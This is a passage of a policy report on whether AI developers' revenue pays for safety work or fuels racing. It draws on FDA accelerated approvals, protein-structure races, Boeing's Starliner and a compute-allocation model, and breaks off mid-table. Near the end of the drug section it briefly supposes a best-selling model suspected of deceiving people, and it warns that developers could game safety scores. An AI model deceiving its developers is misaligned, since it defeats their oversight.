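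METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives too little credit to chips. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so it becomes worthwhile to buy more compute for experiments. Counting that compute separately lowers AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

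(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute as in the same months of 2025. If research compute grew by the same factor, the formula gives a pace about 1.9 times as fast without any extra labour, including work done by AI. This is only a rough check, because part of the extra money went on higher prices, but compute growth on this scale could explain a large part of the doubling. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the growth goes back several years. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

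For the invented developer, the formula gives a pace 2.1 times as fast. Safety researchers would have three times as much compute per year but less than half as much time before each step in capability, so they would have about 40% more compute per step. Whether that leaves them better off depends on the work. Running many tests on a model requires mostly compute, while noticing that the tests measure the wrong thing may take time.

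### A looser policy and a delayed training run

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, described its core as a promise to stop building models if they became too capable for Anthropic to control. Anthropic loosened that promise in 2026. In the revised policy, it says some future precautions may be difficult or impossible without action by the whole industry. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and allows for outside review.

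The change fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm that holds back alone falls behind its rival and gains only a little safety. One would also expect it from a company with more sales to protect. The revision doesn't show which consideration mattered more.

Public reports must be soundly reasoned to replace a promise to stop. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI automating research, and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. Nine months after that report, Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that it "may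 imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI.

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Before this announcement, Mowshowitz had concluded from the original filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

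The training delay will probably have little effect on the race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and the final training of released models is a small part of a developer's research (9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI). A developer that postpones a training run can use the chips for experiments in the meantime and recover much of the lost time later.

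The delay gives Anthropic's staff at least six more weeks to secure their systems and improve their alignment methods before training starts, which may prevent problems that would be harder to fix afterwards. The figure of two to three days doesn't measure how much safer this makes the model. The delay also shows that a developer with record revenue and large bills can hold back voluntarily, but this is an easy case because Anthropic can keep selling its existing models throughout. Holding back for long enough to lose customers would be a much harder test.

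### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how much Anthropic would have spent on safety if its products had failed. Its revenue rose more than thirteenfold in a year, but over the same period it also raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, its models became much more powerful, and AI took over some of its research. Any of these could have changed its safety spending, so even a reliable record of that spending rising alongside revenue would not establish that revenue caused the increase.

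It is hard to tell how revenue affects safety by comparing Anthropic with other developers, because they differ in more than their finances. Google DeepMind has a parent company that could support it without AI sales, but it also has different managers and a much older business to protect. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, but it is far smaller and has released no model for outsiders to examine.

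The cancellation of a large government contract over a political dispute would be a better test, because the developer would have less money but the same models, staff and rivals. Cutting safety research more than capability research would support the claim that revenue pays for safety, while the opposite would suggest that revenue does more to fund the race. Researchers could tell which had happened only if the developer published the shares of its compute that went to each before and after the cancellation, and Anthropic's published safety share covers a single week.

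## Drug development: selling before the proof is complete

American law lets companies sell some drugs before proving that the drugs help patients, if they finish the proof later. These companies' record is some of the best evidence on what happens to testing once a product earns money. A change to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, also raised some drug companies' expected income for reasons unrelated to their research.

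### How accelerated approval works

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after trials show that patients live longer, feel better or function better. This can take many years. In 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, the FDA created a faster route called accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

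The company must then run a confirmatory trial, which tests for the benefit itself, and agree on a completion date with the FDA. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, or if the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval. The company therefore earns an intermediate prize, revenue from sales, before it completes the most important test.

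*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a combined 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. The paper adds that accelerated approval now also solves an economic problem by letting small biotechnology companies earn revenue sooner. Some of the drugs might not otherwise exist. AI developers make a similar argument when they say they need sales to fund frontier research.

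### How often the proof arrives

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre granted from 1992 through 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with late trials.

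The review understates how often trials run late because it counts only late trials that were still unfinished. A trial that ended three years after its deadline would not be among the 35.

A finished trial may also show that the drug doesn't help. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) summarises a study by Liu and two colleagues, who followed 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, granted from 2013 to 2017, for a median of 6.3 years. They counted a drug as beneficial if patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

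| Outcome | Approvals |
| --- | --- |
| Converted to regular approval, with a benefit | 20 |
| Converted to regular approval, without a demonstrated benefit | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Trial still running | 7 |

The surrogate endpoint had therefore correctly predicted a benefit in about half of the 39 approvals with results. The FDA could convert the nine approvals without a demonstrated benefit because it often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. In a larger group of approvals from 2013 to 2023, 29 of 48 conversions relied on surrogate measures, according to *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024). Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, warned that the FDA loses much of its leverage at conversion because getting further trials finished on time or withdrawing the drug then becomes harder.

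The results look better if you count patients instead of approvals. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that about 179,000 Medicare patients used cancer drugs during the early-access period up to 2020. About 80% of them took a drug for a use that the FDA later converted to regular approval, and 17% took one for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. But conversion doesn't prove that a drug benefits patients, and the share who took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn was higher in 2020, at 26%.

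### Why sales weaken the motive to finish

Suppose a drug earns a profit of $200 million a year until its patent expires, and the company can finish the confirmatory trial a year sooner at no extra cost. When the company can't sell the drug until the trial succeeds, finishing sooner adds a year of profit if the drug works. With a 60% chance of success, that year is worth an expected $120 million.

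If the drug is already on sale, finishing a year sooner has an expected cost of $80 million, because success preserves existing sales while failure ends them a year earlier. Success may also bring in new customers, since insurers restrict drugs with uncertain benefits and regular approval often covers more patients. The last column assumes that these customers would add $100 million a year.

| Chance that the trial succeeds | Sales wait for the trial | Drug already on sale | Drug already on sale, and success adds $100 million a year |
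| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | +$60 million | −$140 million | −$110 million |
| 60% | +$120 million | −$80 million | −$20 million |
| 80% | +$160 million | −$40 million | +$40 million |

Early sales most weaken a company's motive to finish testing a drug when the company doubts that the drug works. A company that expects success may still hurry, so the companies that gain most from delay are those whose drugs most need checking.

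*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA granted between 1992 and 2022 and had converted to full approval by August 2024.

| Feature | Median years to conversion with it | Median years to conversion without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least intermediate benefit in the first trial | 2.4 | 3.8 |
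| Longer survival in the confirmatory trial | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| The label's most serious type of safety warning | 4.6 | 2.9 |

Weaker drugs took longer, perhaps because a modest benefit takes more patients and more time to detect than a large one. The data can't separate this statistical effect from deliberate delay by drugmakers for financial reasons, and they leave out 34 approvals whose trials hadn't led to a decision.

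Craven (2025) reports in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* that doctors used certain cancer drugs less after a negative confirmatory trial, even though the drugs stayed on the market for other conditions. A company with doubts about its drug therefore risks losing sales if it finishes the trial. Meanwhile, HCPLive quotes researchers who studied approvals from 2012 to 2021 and concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

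Sarepta Therapeutics, which makes drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is the best-known case. In 2016, the FDA approved its drug Exondys 51, which raises levels of a missing muscle protein. Patients in the trials reached less than 1% of the normal level, but key FDA staff thought they would need at least 10% to benefit. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory results and, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, still sells the drug. In November 2025, it published results for two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients who took them showed no statistically significant advantage in climbing stairs over patients on a placebo. Sarepta still plans to seek regular approval for them.

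Sales also create customers who resist losing the product. Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, costs $3.2 million per patient. It failed the main test in its confirmatory trial, but the FDA gave it regular approval anyway and extended accelerated approval to patients who could no longer walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping it. Patients and their parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA let treatment resume for those who could still walk.

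### Delays that companies don't choose

Many delays have other causes. A volunteer in a confirmatory trial may receive a placebo or an older treatment, so people have less reason to join once they can get the new drug from their own doctor. Early sales can therefore slow a trial even when the company wants to finish it. Trials for rare diseases are also harder to fill because few people have the disease.

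A trial can also be delayed when a better drug becomes the standard of care, because doctors may no longer be willing to give patients the trial's comparison treatment. FDA's *Project Confirm* lists enrolment problems among the causes of delay in cancer trials. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag* also cites changes in a drug's ownership, since the new owner has to take over the trial as well.

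Some companies lack the money for a confirmatory trial. In Pink Sheet's *US FDA says confirmatory trials should start before accelerated approval*, Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's senior cancer official, warned about a company that isn't "adequately capitalized" and wants to get onto the market with a very small study. Early revenue can pay for such a company's confirmatory trial, but it can also reduce the company's desire to complete it. More revenue would help only if money was the main obstacle.

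### The 2022 law

By 2022, some companies hadn't enrolled any patients in their confirmatory trial, or even settled its design, more than a year after approval. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* gives this as one reason Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act that December. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must also report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw drugs through a faster procedure.

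A trial counts as under way only if it has a realistic completion date, signs of progress towards that date, and a first group of enrolled patients. If the FDA requires a trial to be under way, it doesn't intend to approve the drug until the company meets that condition. The FDA can also require the company to finish enrolment before approval, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

This rule puts pressure on the company before the first sale, while it still wants FDA approval. It also makes enrolment easier, because patients can't yet get the drug elsewhere. Drug manufacturers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they mostly supported the change for this reason.

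Older data suggest that the rule should help. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was running at the time of approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. FDA figures in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* give averages of 3 and 4.9 years. But companies that started early may have had more money or more confidence in their drugs, so forcing the others to start early may save less time than these gaps imply. Part of each gap also comes from counting time from approval, when a trial already running is closer to its end. The rule's effect in cancer is also limited, because four-fifths of the converted approvals already had a trial running.

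There is still little evidence about the law's effect. Companies have contested a withdrawal only three times. The process took 11 months for the breast cancer use of Avastin and 30 months for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. Under the new procedure, it took 7 months for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the FDA had begun to withdraw cancer approvals more often before the law existed. For most drugs approved since 2022, too little time has passed to tell whether confirmatory trials finish sooner.

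Withdrawing failed drugs faster could backfire by itself, because it gives a drug's maker more to gain from leaving a trial unfinished. The FDA also has to threaten withdrawal for unjustified delay, and be willing to follow through while patients are asking for the drug.

A company can also avoid having to confirm a drug's benefit if the FDA grants regular approval on a surrogate endpoint from the start. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of 385 cancer approvals between 2006 and 2025. In recent years, most approvals that relied on surrogates were regular ones, which the researchers call problematic because it removes a "safety net". The share of all approvals based on tumour response rose from 10% in 2006–2010 to 43% in 2021–2025, while the share based on survival fell from 40% to 19%. The 2022 law didn't cause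 this trend, which began long before it, but stricter rules for accelerated approval make regular approval more attractive.

### What drug companies do with extra income

Accelerated approval changes both a company's income and its obligations, so studying it can't isolate the effect of income. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021) used a policy change that, for some companies, affected only income. In 2003, Congress passed Medicare Part D, which from 2006 covered drugs that older Americans take at home. Companies that sold many drugs to older people could expect more revenue, especially if their patents had years left.

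Krieger and colleagues compared companies that matched on their share of older customers and on how long their patents had left. A company with many older customers might start new projects because that market had grown, and one with long patents might be at a different stage of development from its rivals. Suppose two companies each sell one drug that earns 75% of its revenue from older patients and one that earns 50%. The first company's patent on the 50% drug is about to expire, as is the second company's patent on the 75% drug. They have the same customers and equally old patents, but the first gains more from Part D. The study's measure of exposure is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6 for the first company and 0.4 for the second.

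Across 270 companies, a rise of 0.41 in this measure led to about 11% more new drug candidates. By that estimate, the first company in the example would start about 5% more new candidates than the second. The companies began to respond in 2004, before Part D took effect, so expected income was enough to change their plans.

The increase came from novel drugs, meaning molecules structurally unlike earlier candidates. Krieger and colleagues found no clear increase in close copies. Novel drugs are less likely to win approval, but their patents are worth more on average. Companies that gained from Part D also began developing more drugs for children. Medicare could not have affected demand for those drugs, so this is good evidence that the extra money itself led companies to develop more drugs.

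Krieger and colleagues favour the explanation that raising outside capital is costly. A company that might run short of cash avoids projects that could fail, and extra income makes it more willing to take them on. Companies with little cash responded to Part D, while those with plenty showed no statistically significant response. But the difference between the two groups was not always significant.

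*Expected Profits and the Scientific Novelty of Innovation*, another study of Part D, suggests the opposite. It found more investment in established scientific approaches, with some evidence of novel combinations of them. The two studies define novelty differently, one by a molecule's structure and the other by the science behind it, so a drug can count as novel in one and conventional in the other. The evidence that revenue raises research spending is stronger than the evidence that it makes the research more original.

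The result gives some support to the argument that revenue pays for safety. A company worried about next year's cash is unlikely to fund much research into whether a future model might deceive its developer, because that research is uncertain and may never earn anything. But a more novel project isn't necessarily a safer one, and an AI developer made bolder by its income could put the money into a more ambitious model instead. The patents in this study also gave drug companies secure revenue, which AI developers mostly lack. Anthropic has plenty of cash, like the drug companies that showed no clear response.

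### Money follows what companies can measure soon

Medicare changed how much drug companies had to spend. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) examined how the wait for a result affects where research money goes. It matched data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with the survival rates of eligible patients.

A trial that measures survival takes longer when patients live longer. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while one for early prostate cancer took 18. A patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually apply for it when they discover the drug. If each trial had started on the day of the application, the first drug would have had 17 years of patent-protected sales and the second 2. A private company paid for the 3-year trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one.

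The same pattern appeared across all cancers. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survive five years, and just over 6,000 were for patients whose cancer hadn't spread, about 70% of whom do. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

A shortage of scientific ideas for treating early cancers is unlikely to explain why companies neglect them. Budish and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at cancers for which the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, so that a trial doesn't have to wait for deaths. Among those cancers, longer survival did not go with less research, although it did among others.

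All else equal, a government would also prefer quick results, since patients benefit sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private trials, and found that private research fell more steeply as the wait for results grew. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long waits. Patents and impatient managers could both contribute to the steeper decline in private research, and the data can't show which matters more.

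Like research on early cancers, work on catastrophic risk is at a disadvantage because its results take a long time to appear. Gains in capability and fixes for product faults show results much sooner. An accepted early measure of catastrophic risk could attract investment, as surrogate endpoints did for some cancers.

The measure would have to predict the actual risk, though. In about half of the cancer drug approvals that Liu and colleagues followed to a result, the early evidence had not led to a demonstrated benefit. Cancer researchers can check whether tumour shrinkage predicts survival, but AI researchers can't check a test score against a catastrophe that has never happened. If sales depended on the score, developers would have a reason to improve it whether or not the risk fell.

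### Testing a drug and testing an AI model

Drug companies face much stricter rules than AI developers. They have to convince a regulator before their first sale, even under accelerated approval, while AI developers largely decide for themselves when a model is ready. A drug company and the FDA also agree on what the trial will measure and when it should end. If early sales weaken testing even under those conditions, AI developers' promises to finish safety work after release deserve less confidence.

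Early release is also more urgent for drugs than for chatbots. Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious diseases with few other treatments, and some patients would die while waiting for proof. Most users of a new chatbot could keep using the old one for another three months.

AI models also change much faster than drugs. At the end of a three-year trial, a drug is still the same molecule, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times in that period. A duty to complete tests after release would have to set a deadline of weeks or also cover the developer's later models.

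A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, unlike an AI catastrophe. Doctors and insurers watch for that harm, and withdrawing the drug prevents most further harm, whereas withdrawing a dangerous AI model might come too late. Patents also keep competitors from selling the same molecule, so a careful drug company can finish a trial without losing its whole market to a faster rival.

A failed trial may end a drug, because the company can't repair a molecule that doesn't work. An AI developer that finds a fault can often retrain the model or add a safeguard and keep selling it, so testing for ordinary faults threatens its revenue much less than a trial threatens a drug company's. But a developer that suspected its best-selling model of deceiving people, and knew no reliable way to stop it, would be closer to a drug company that expects its trial to fail. It would gain more by postponing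 the test as the model's sales grew.

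## Two other research races: protein structures and crewed spacecraft

Biologists who determine protein structures have no patent to protect them from faster rivals, and whoever publishes first gets more of the credit. Because they can measure the quality of their work objectively, their field is a good place to test how racing affects quality. Crewed spaceflight offers a rougher comparison, between two companies that NASA paid to do the same job. One of them, SpaceX, was already earning money from closely related hardware.

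### How biologists race to publish

Drug designers often need to know a protein's shape. To find it, most biologists grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them, and adjust a model of the atoms until it fits the pattern of scattered rays. Growing better crystals and adjusting the model further make the structure more accurate, but both take time. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

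In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) modelled two scientists who may be working on the same protein. Neither can see whether the other has started. Each decides how much to invest in starting the project and then how long to work before publishing. Working longer improves the structure but gives the rival a better chance of publishing first.

Suppose a structure reaches 63% of its possible quality after one year and 86% after two. Scientists discount the future at 10% a year, and a rival, if there is one, started up to a year earlier or later. Hill and Stein's equations then give the following choices:

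| Chance that a rival is working on the protein | Second place earns half the credit | Second place earns 80% of the credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.2 years, 89% quality | 2.3 years, 90% quality |
| 50% | 1.6 years, 80% quality | 2.0 years, 87% quality |
| 90% | 1.3 years, 72% quality | 1.8 years, 83% quality |

The numbers in this table would be the same for a more important protein, because importance multiplies the rewards for careful and hasty work equally. Scientists hurry more on important proteins only because those proteins attract more rivals. If AI markets work the same way, growing sales cause harm mainly by attracting competitors.

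### Lower quality on the most important proteins

Hill and Stein tested the model on 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein in the archive. Their quality index combines the level of detail in the X-ray data, how well the structure fits data held back for checking, and the share of the protein's building blocks at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these measures itself, so researchers can't inflate them.

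They measured a protein's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure within three years. The prediction used only facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so it is a rough measure of what scientists expected.

Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10% chance of being in a late-stage race between two teams, compared with 6% at the 10th percentile. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

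The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, and it persisted when they compared projects led by the same scientist. These results suggest that the gap does not arise mainly because important proteins are harder to model.

The best check compared structural-genomics groups, which receive public funding to map a wide variety of proteins, with other laboratories. The structural-genomics groups have less reason to race because they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for the other laboratories. Both did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, but as potential rose, quality fell much more steeply in the other laboratories. The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins.

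If difficulty alone explained the decline, it should have been similar in both groups. Subtracting the public groups' pattern leaves a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They consider this estimate cautious because the public groups may also race a little. But the comparison is imperfect, because the public groups had larger teams and usually worked on simpler proteins.

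Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a rival was almost certainly working on a similar project expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who imagined nobody was. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. Scientists may not like to admit they would cut corners, so the survey is better evidence of haste than of how much quality suffers.

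Other researchers later repaired most of the damage by solving the same protein structures again, but this usually meant growing new crystals and starting almost from scratch. The first improvement appeared after an average of 3.1 years. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including those that were no better than the original, so it probably overstates the cost of racing.

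### How far a structure resembles an AI product

A protein structure can be a step towards a new drug, and the team that solves it earns credit long before anyone develops the drug. This early credit resembles the stage prizes in contest theory. Teams also compete for it, because the first to solve a structure gets more credit.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention. A race can therefore make people hurry even when the loser still gets some reward. This is relevant to AI, where a developer with the second-best model can still sell it.

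Credit can help a scientist win a grant or a promotion, but unlike product revenue, it isn't cash that a laboratory can spend on better crystals. Hill and Stein's results therefore support the argument that rewards for being first encourage haste, but they can't show whether product revenue pays for safety.

Scientists also risk less than AI developers do. A team that publishes a poor structure usually keeps its credit, and others can correct the structure later.

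Structural biologists once had an informal custom to prevent rushed work. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually let that team determine its structure without competition. Competition could still speed up the uncertain search for a crystal, but not the careful work that followed. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

### Two companies with the same job

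After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it relied on Russian spacecraft to take astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014, it awarded fixed-price contracts to SpaceX and Boeing, which would own their vehicles and sell flights to NASA. Both companies agreed to have the vehicles ready by 2017. The table draws on *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* and *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, both from the NASA Office of Inspector General.

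| | SpaceX | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original contract | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Earlier experience | Cargo flights to the station since 2012 with a related capsule | Long experience of spaceflight, and parts that had flown before |
| Certified to carry crews | 2020 | 2027 at the earliest |
| Crewed flights by mid-2026 | 12 completed missions | One test flight, whose crew came home with SpaceX |

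SpaceX's cargo and crew capsules both fly on its Falcon 9 rocket, which also launches satellites for paying customers. The company therefore had revenue and flight records from related hardware before it carried a crew.

A fixed price gives a company a reason to build a vehicle properly the first time, because the company normally pays for its own mistakes. It also gives the company a reason to save money on tests, especially if the customer doesn't look closely.

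### Faults that survived the test flights

NASA's 312-page investigation report on Boeing's Starliner capsule, quoted at length in The Space Review's *We failed them*, describes warnings that began before the capsule's first flight. Tests before that uncrewed flight in 2019 showed that the thrusters, the small engines that steer the capsule, might get hotter than engineers had qualified them to withstand. Thrusters failed on that flight and on a second uncrewed flight in 2022.

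After the first flight, NASA classified the problems as a "high visibility close call" and planned interviews about safety culture at Boeing. But Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said in 2026 that the investigations after both flights had often stopped before finding the root cause. Engineers sometimes treated a symptom or accepted a failure as unexplained.

In June 2024, NASA launched two astronauts without having resolved the heating problem. As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. It docked only after four of them recovered. NASA later brought the capsule back without the astronauts. On the way down, a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving one backup for that direction of control. The investigation found that losing the backup would have killed any crew aboard.

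The inspector general found that NASA had also not used its limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator data beforehand, so it never fully analysed the failures in simulation.

The investigation identified three organisational root causes. NASA's hands-off approach had left it with too little knowledge of the vehicle, Boeing's engineering had allowed the thrusters to operate outside their qualified range, and NASA had accepted greater risk because it wanted two successful providers. Witnesses said managers in the programme believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched.

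For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the launch was officially less than six months away. David Robinson described similar pressure at OpenAI, although here much of it came from the customer, NASA. Contest theory predicts that payments can keep a weaker competitor in a race. NASA wanted to keep Boeing in the race, which made it harder for the agency to reject Boeing's vehicle.

NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, criticised the agency for not declaring a mishap or close call while the astronauts were still in orbit. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said declaring one would have made it much clearer who should decide how to bring them home. In its 2025 report, the panel warned more generally that buying spaceflight as a service blurs accountability for safety, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges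 in low Earth orbit*.

### Who paid for the delays

Despite the fixed price, NASA agreed to pay Boeing more than the contract price for four missions, the NASA Office of Inspector General found in a 2019 audit. The agency did this partly to make up for Boeing's 13-month delay and partly to keep the company as a second provider. The office's later overview puts the unnecessary payments at $187 million, but its 2026 audit announcement says it questioned $43 million in 2019.

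NASA has since spent $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights that replaced Starliner missions. The inspector general also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorised further flights too early. Starliner's next flight will be another test, carrying only cargo. In June 2026, that flight was possibly still a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

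Boeing has also had to work on repairs, but the inspector general doesn't separate Boeing's costs from NASA's. The office says only that NASA and the two companies have invested several billion dollars beyond the contracts. These figures therefore don't show how much of the cost of failure Boeing bore under its fixed-price contract.

### Money or flight experience

A lack of money probably didn't cause Starliner's faults. Boeing's contract was worth $1.6 billion more than SpaceX's, and NASA agreed to pay Boeing extra. Cargo income may have helped SpaceX finance its crewed capsule, but the inspector general's reports don't show how SpaceX spent that income.

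Flight experience is a more plausible advantage. SpaceX had been flying Cargo Dragon for eight years when NASA certified its crewed capsule. Cargo Dragon brings experiments back to Earth, so, like a crewed capsule, it has to survive re-entry. A fault on a cargo flight can destroy equipment but doesn't endanger a crew.

Boeing also had experience, but the inspector general concluded that the company's history and its use of parts that had already flown made NASA overconfident in it. According to New Space Economy, the investigation found that engineers had relied too heavily on designs approved for different applications. A part's good record is useful only if the new vehicle puts it under similar conditions.

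SpaceX also had serious hardware and software problems and received certification three years late. The companies differed in their designs, managers and engineering methods, any of which could explain why one succeeded sooner. Two companies are too few to show whether earlier revenue makes a later product safer.

### What a company had to do to earn the payoff

A biologist could earn credit for being first with a poor structure, but SpaceX needed a working rocket and capsule to deliver cargo to the station. There is strong evidence that rewards for being first lowered quality in structural biology. The idea that cargo revenue improved SpaceX's crewed capsule is only a reasonable guess, based on the shared hardware and the order of events.

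Starliner also shows that a contract for working hardware is not enough if the buyer doesn't check the hardware or is unwilling to reject it. The inspector general's first recommendation in 2026 (quoted in Zimmerman, *NASA's IG*) was to defer payments for a later Starliner mission until NASA had certified the capsule. Early payment causes a similar problem in accelerated drug approval.

AI products fall somewhere between a protein structure and a cargo flight. A coding assistant has to work well enough for customers to keep paying, so its revenue can reward reliability as well as speed. But customers test it only on the tasks they give it. Starliner's thrusters are a reason not to assume that a component will remain safe under harsher conditions. Similarly, a more capable version of a model that has served millions of customers may still fail when its developer gives it control over other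 systems.

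## Rules that would tie product revenue to safety

A rule can change what a developer must do to earn interim revenue, how it spends the money, or who receives it. Most such proposals are meant to increase safety work or slow the race. But a rule that pays for safety research may leave developers with just as much to gain from being ahead, and one that cuts their revenue gives them less to lose in a disaster.

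### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

A developer that immediately needs more compute for safety research must take it from customers or from capability research. In the paper on compute allocation, Gan asks which source reduces the danger more for each unit of service that customers lose. The scenario uses the same starting figures as Gan's racing model: 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety research, 45% serving customers, and a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff period. A regulator then changes the split for a single developer. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no level of capability may be delayed by more than 12 months.

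Moving compute to safety from capability research slows development, while moving it from customers does not. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means the developer spends longer at each dangerous level. In the baseline, the extra learning matters more, so a unit of compute moved from capability research to safety lowers the hazard 25% more than a unit moved from customers.

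Slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free once the developer no longer needs capability research. The harm from the second delay depends on how much of that compute can serve customers, since hardware built for training may be poorly suited to that. The table shows how much each source lowers the hazard per unit of lost service.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Customers can use 95% of compute afterwards | Customers can use only 45% |
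| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Compute for extra safety research can come from customers or from capability research. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5% of compute after the takeoff period, a share Gan calls the funding threshold. The compute should come from customers when their share is above the threshold, and from both when it is below.

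In the baseline, the timing of safety research matters more than whether its compute comes from customers or capability research. If customers give up the same share of compute throughout, safety research rises to 14.8% of compute and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If safety research instead starts with more than a third of compute and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability, the chance falls to 51%, and customers lose the same total amount of service. Early safety work protects against more of the later danger, and taking a given share of compute from customers early removes less service because models are weaker and compute is scarcer. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

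These figures are outputs of a scenario, not estimates of the real risk. With a starting chance of 25%, the same approach gives 14%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one test where the danger continues, a customer-funded rule with constant shares leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

### What reverses the answer

Several assumptions can change who should pay, as Gan's results show:

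| Assumption | Baseline | Research should pay too, even if customers can use all the freed compute | Customers should pay, even if they can use none of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
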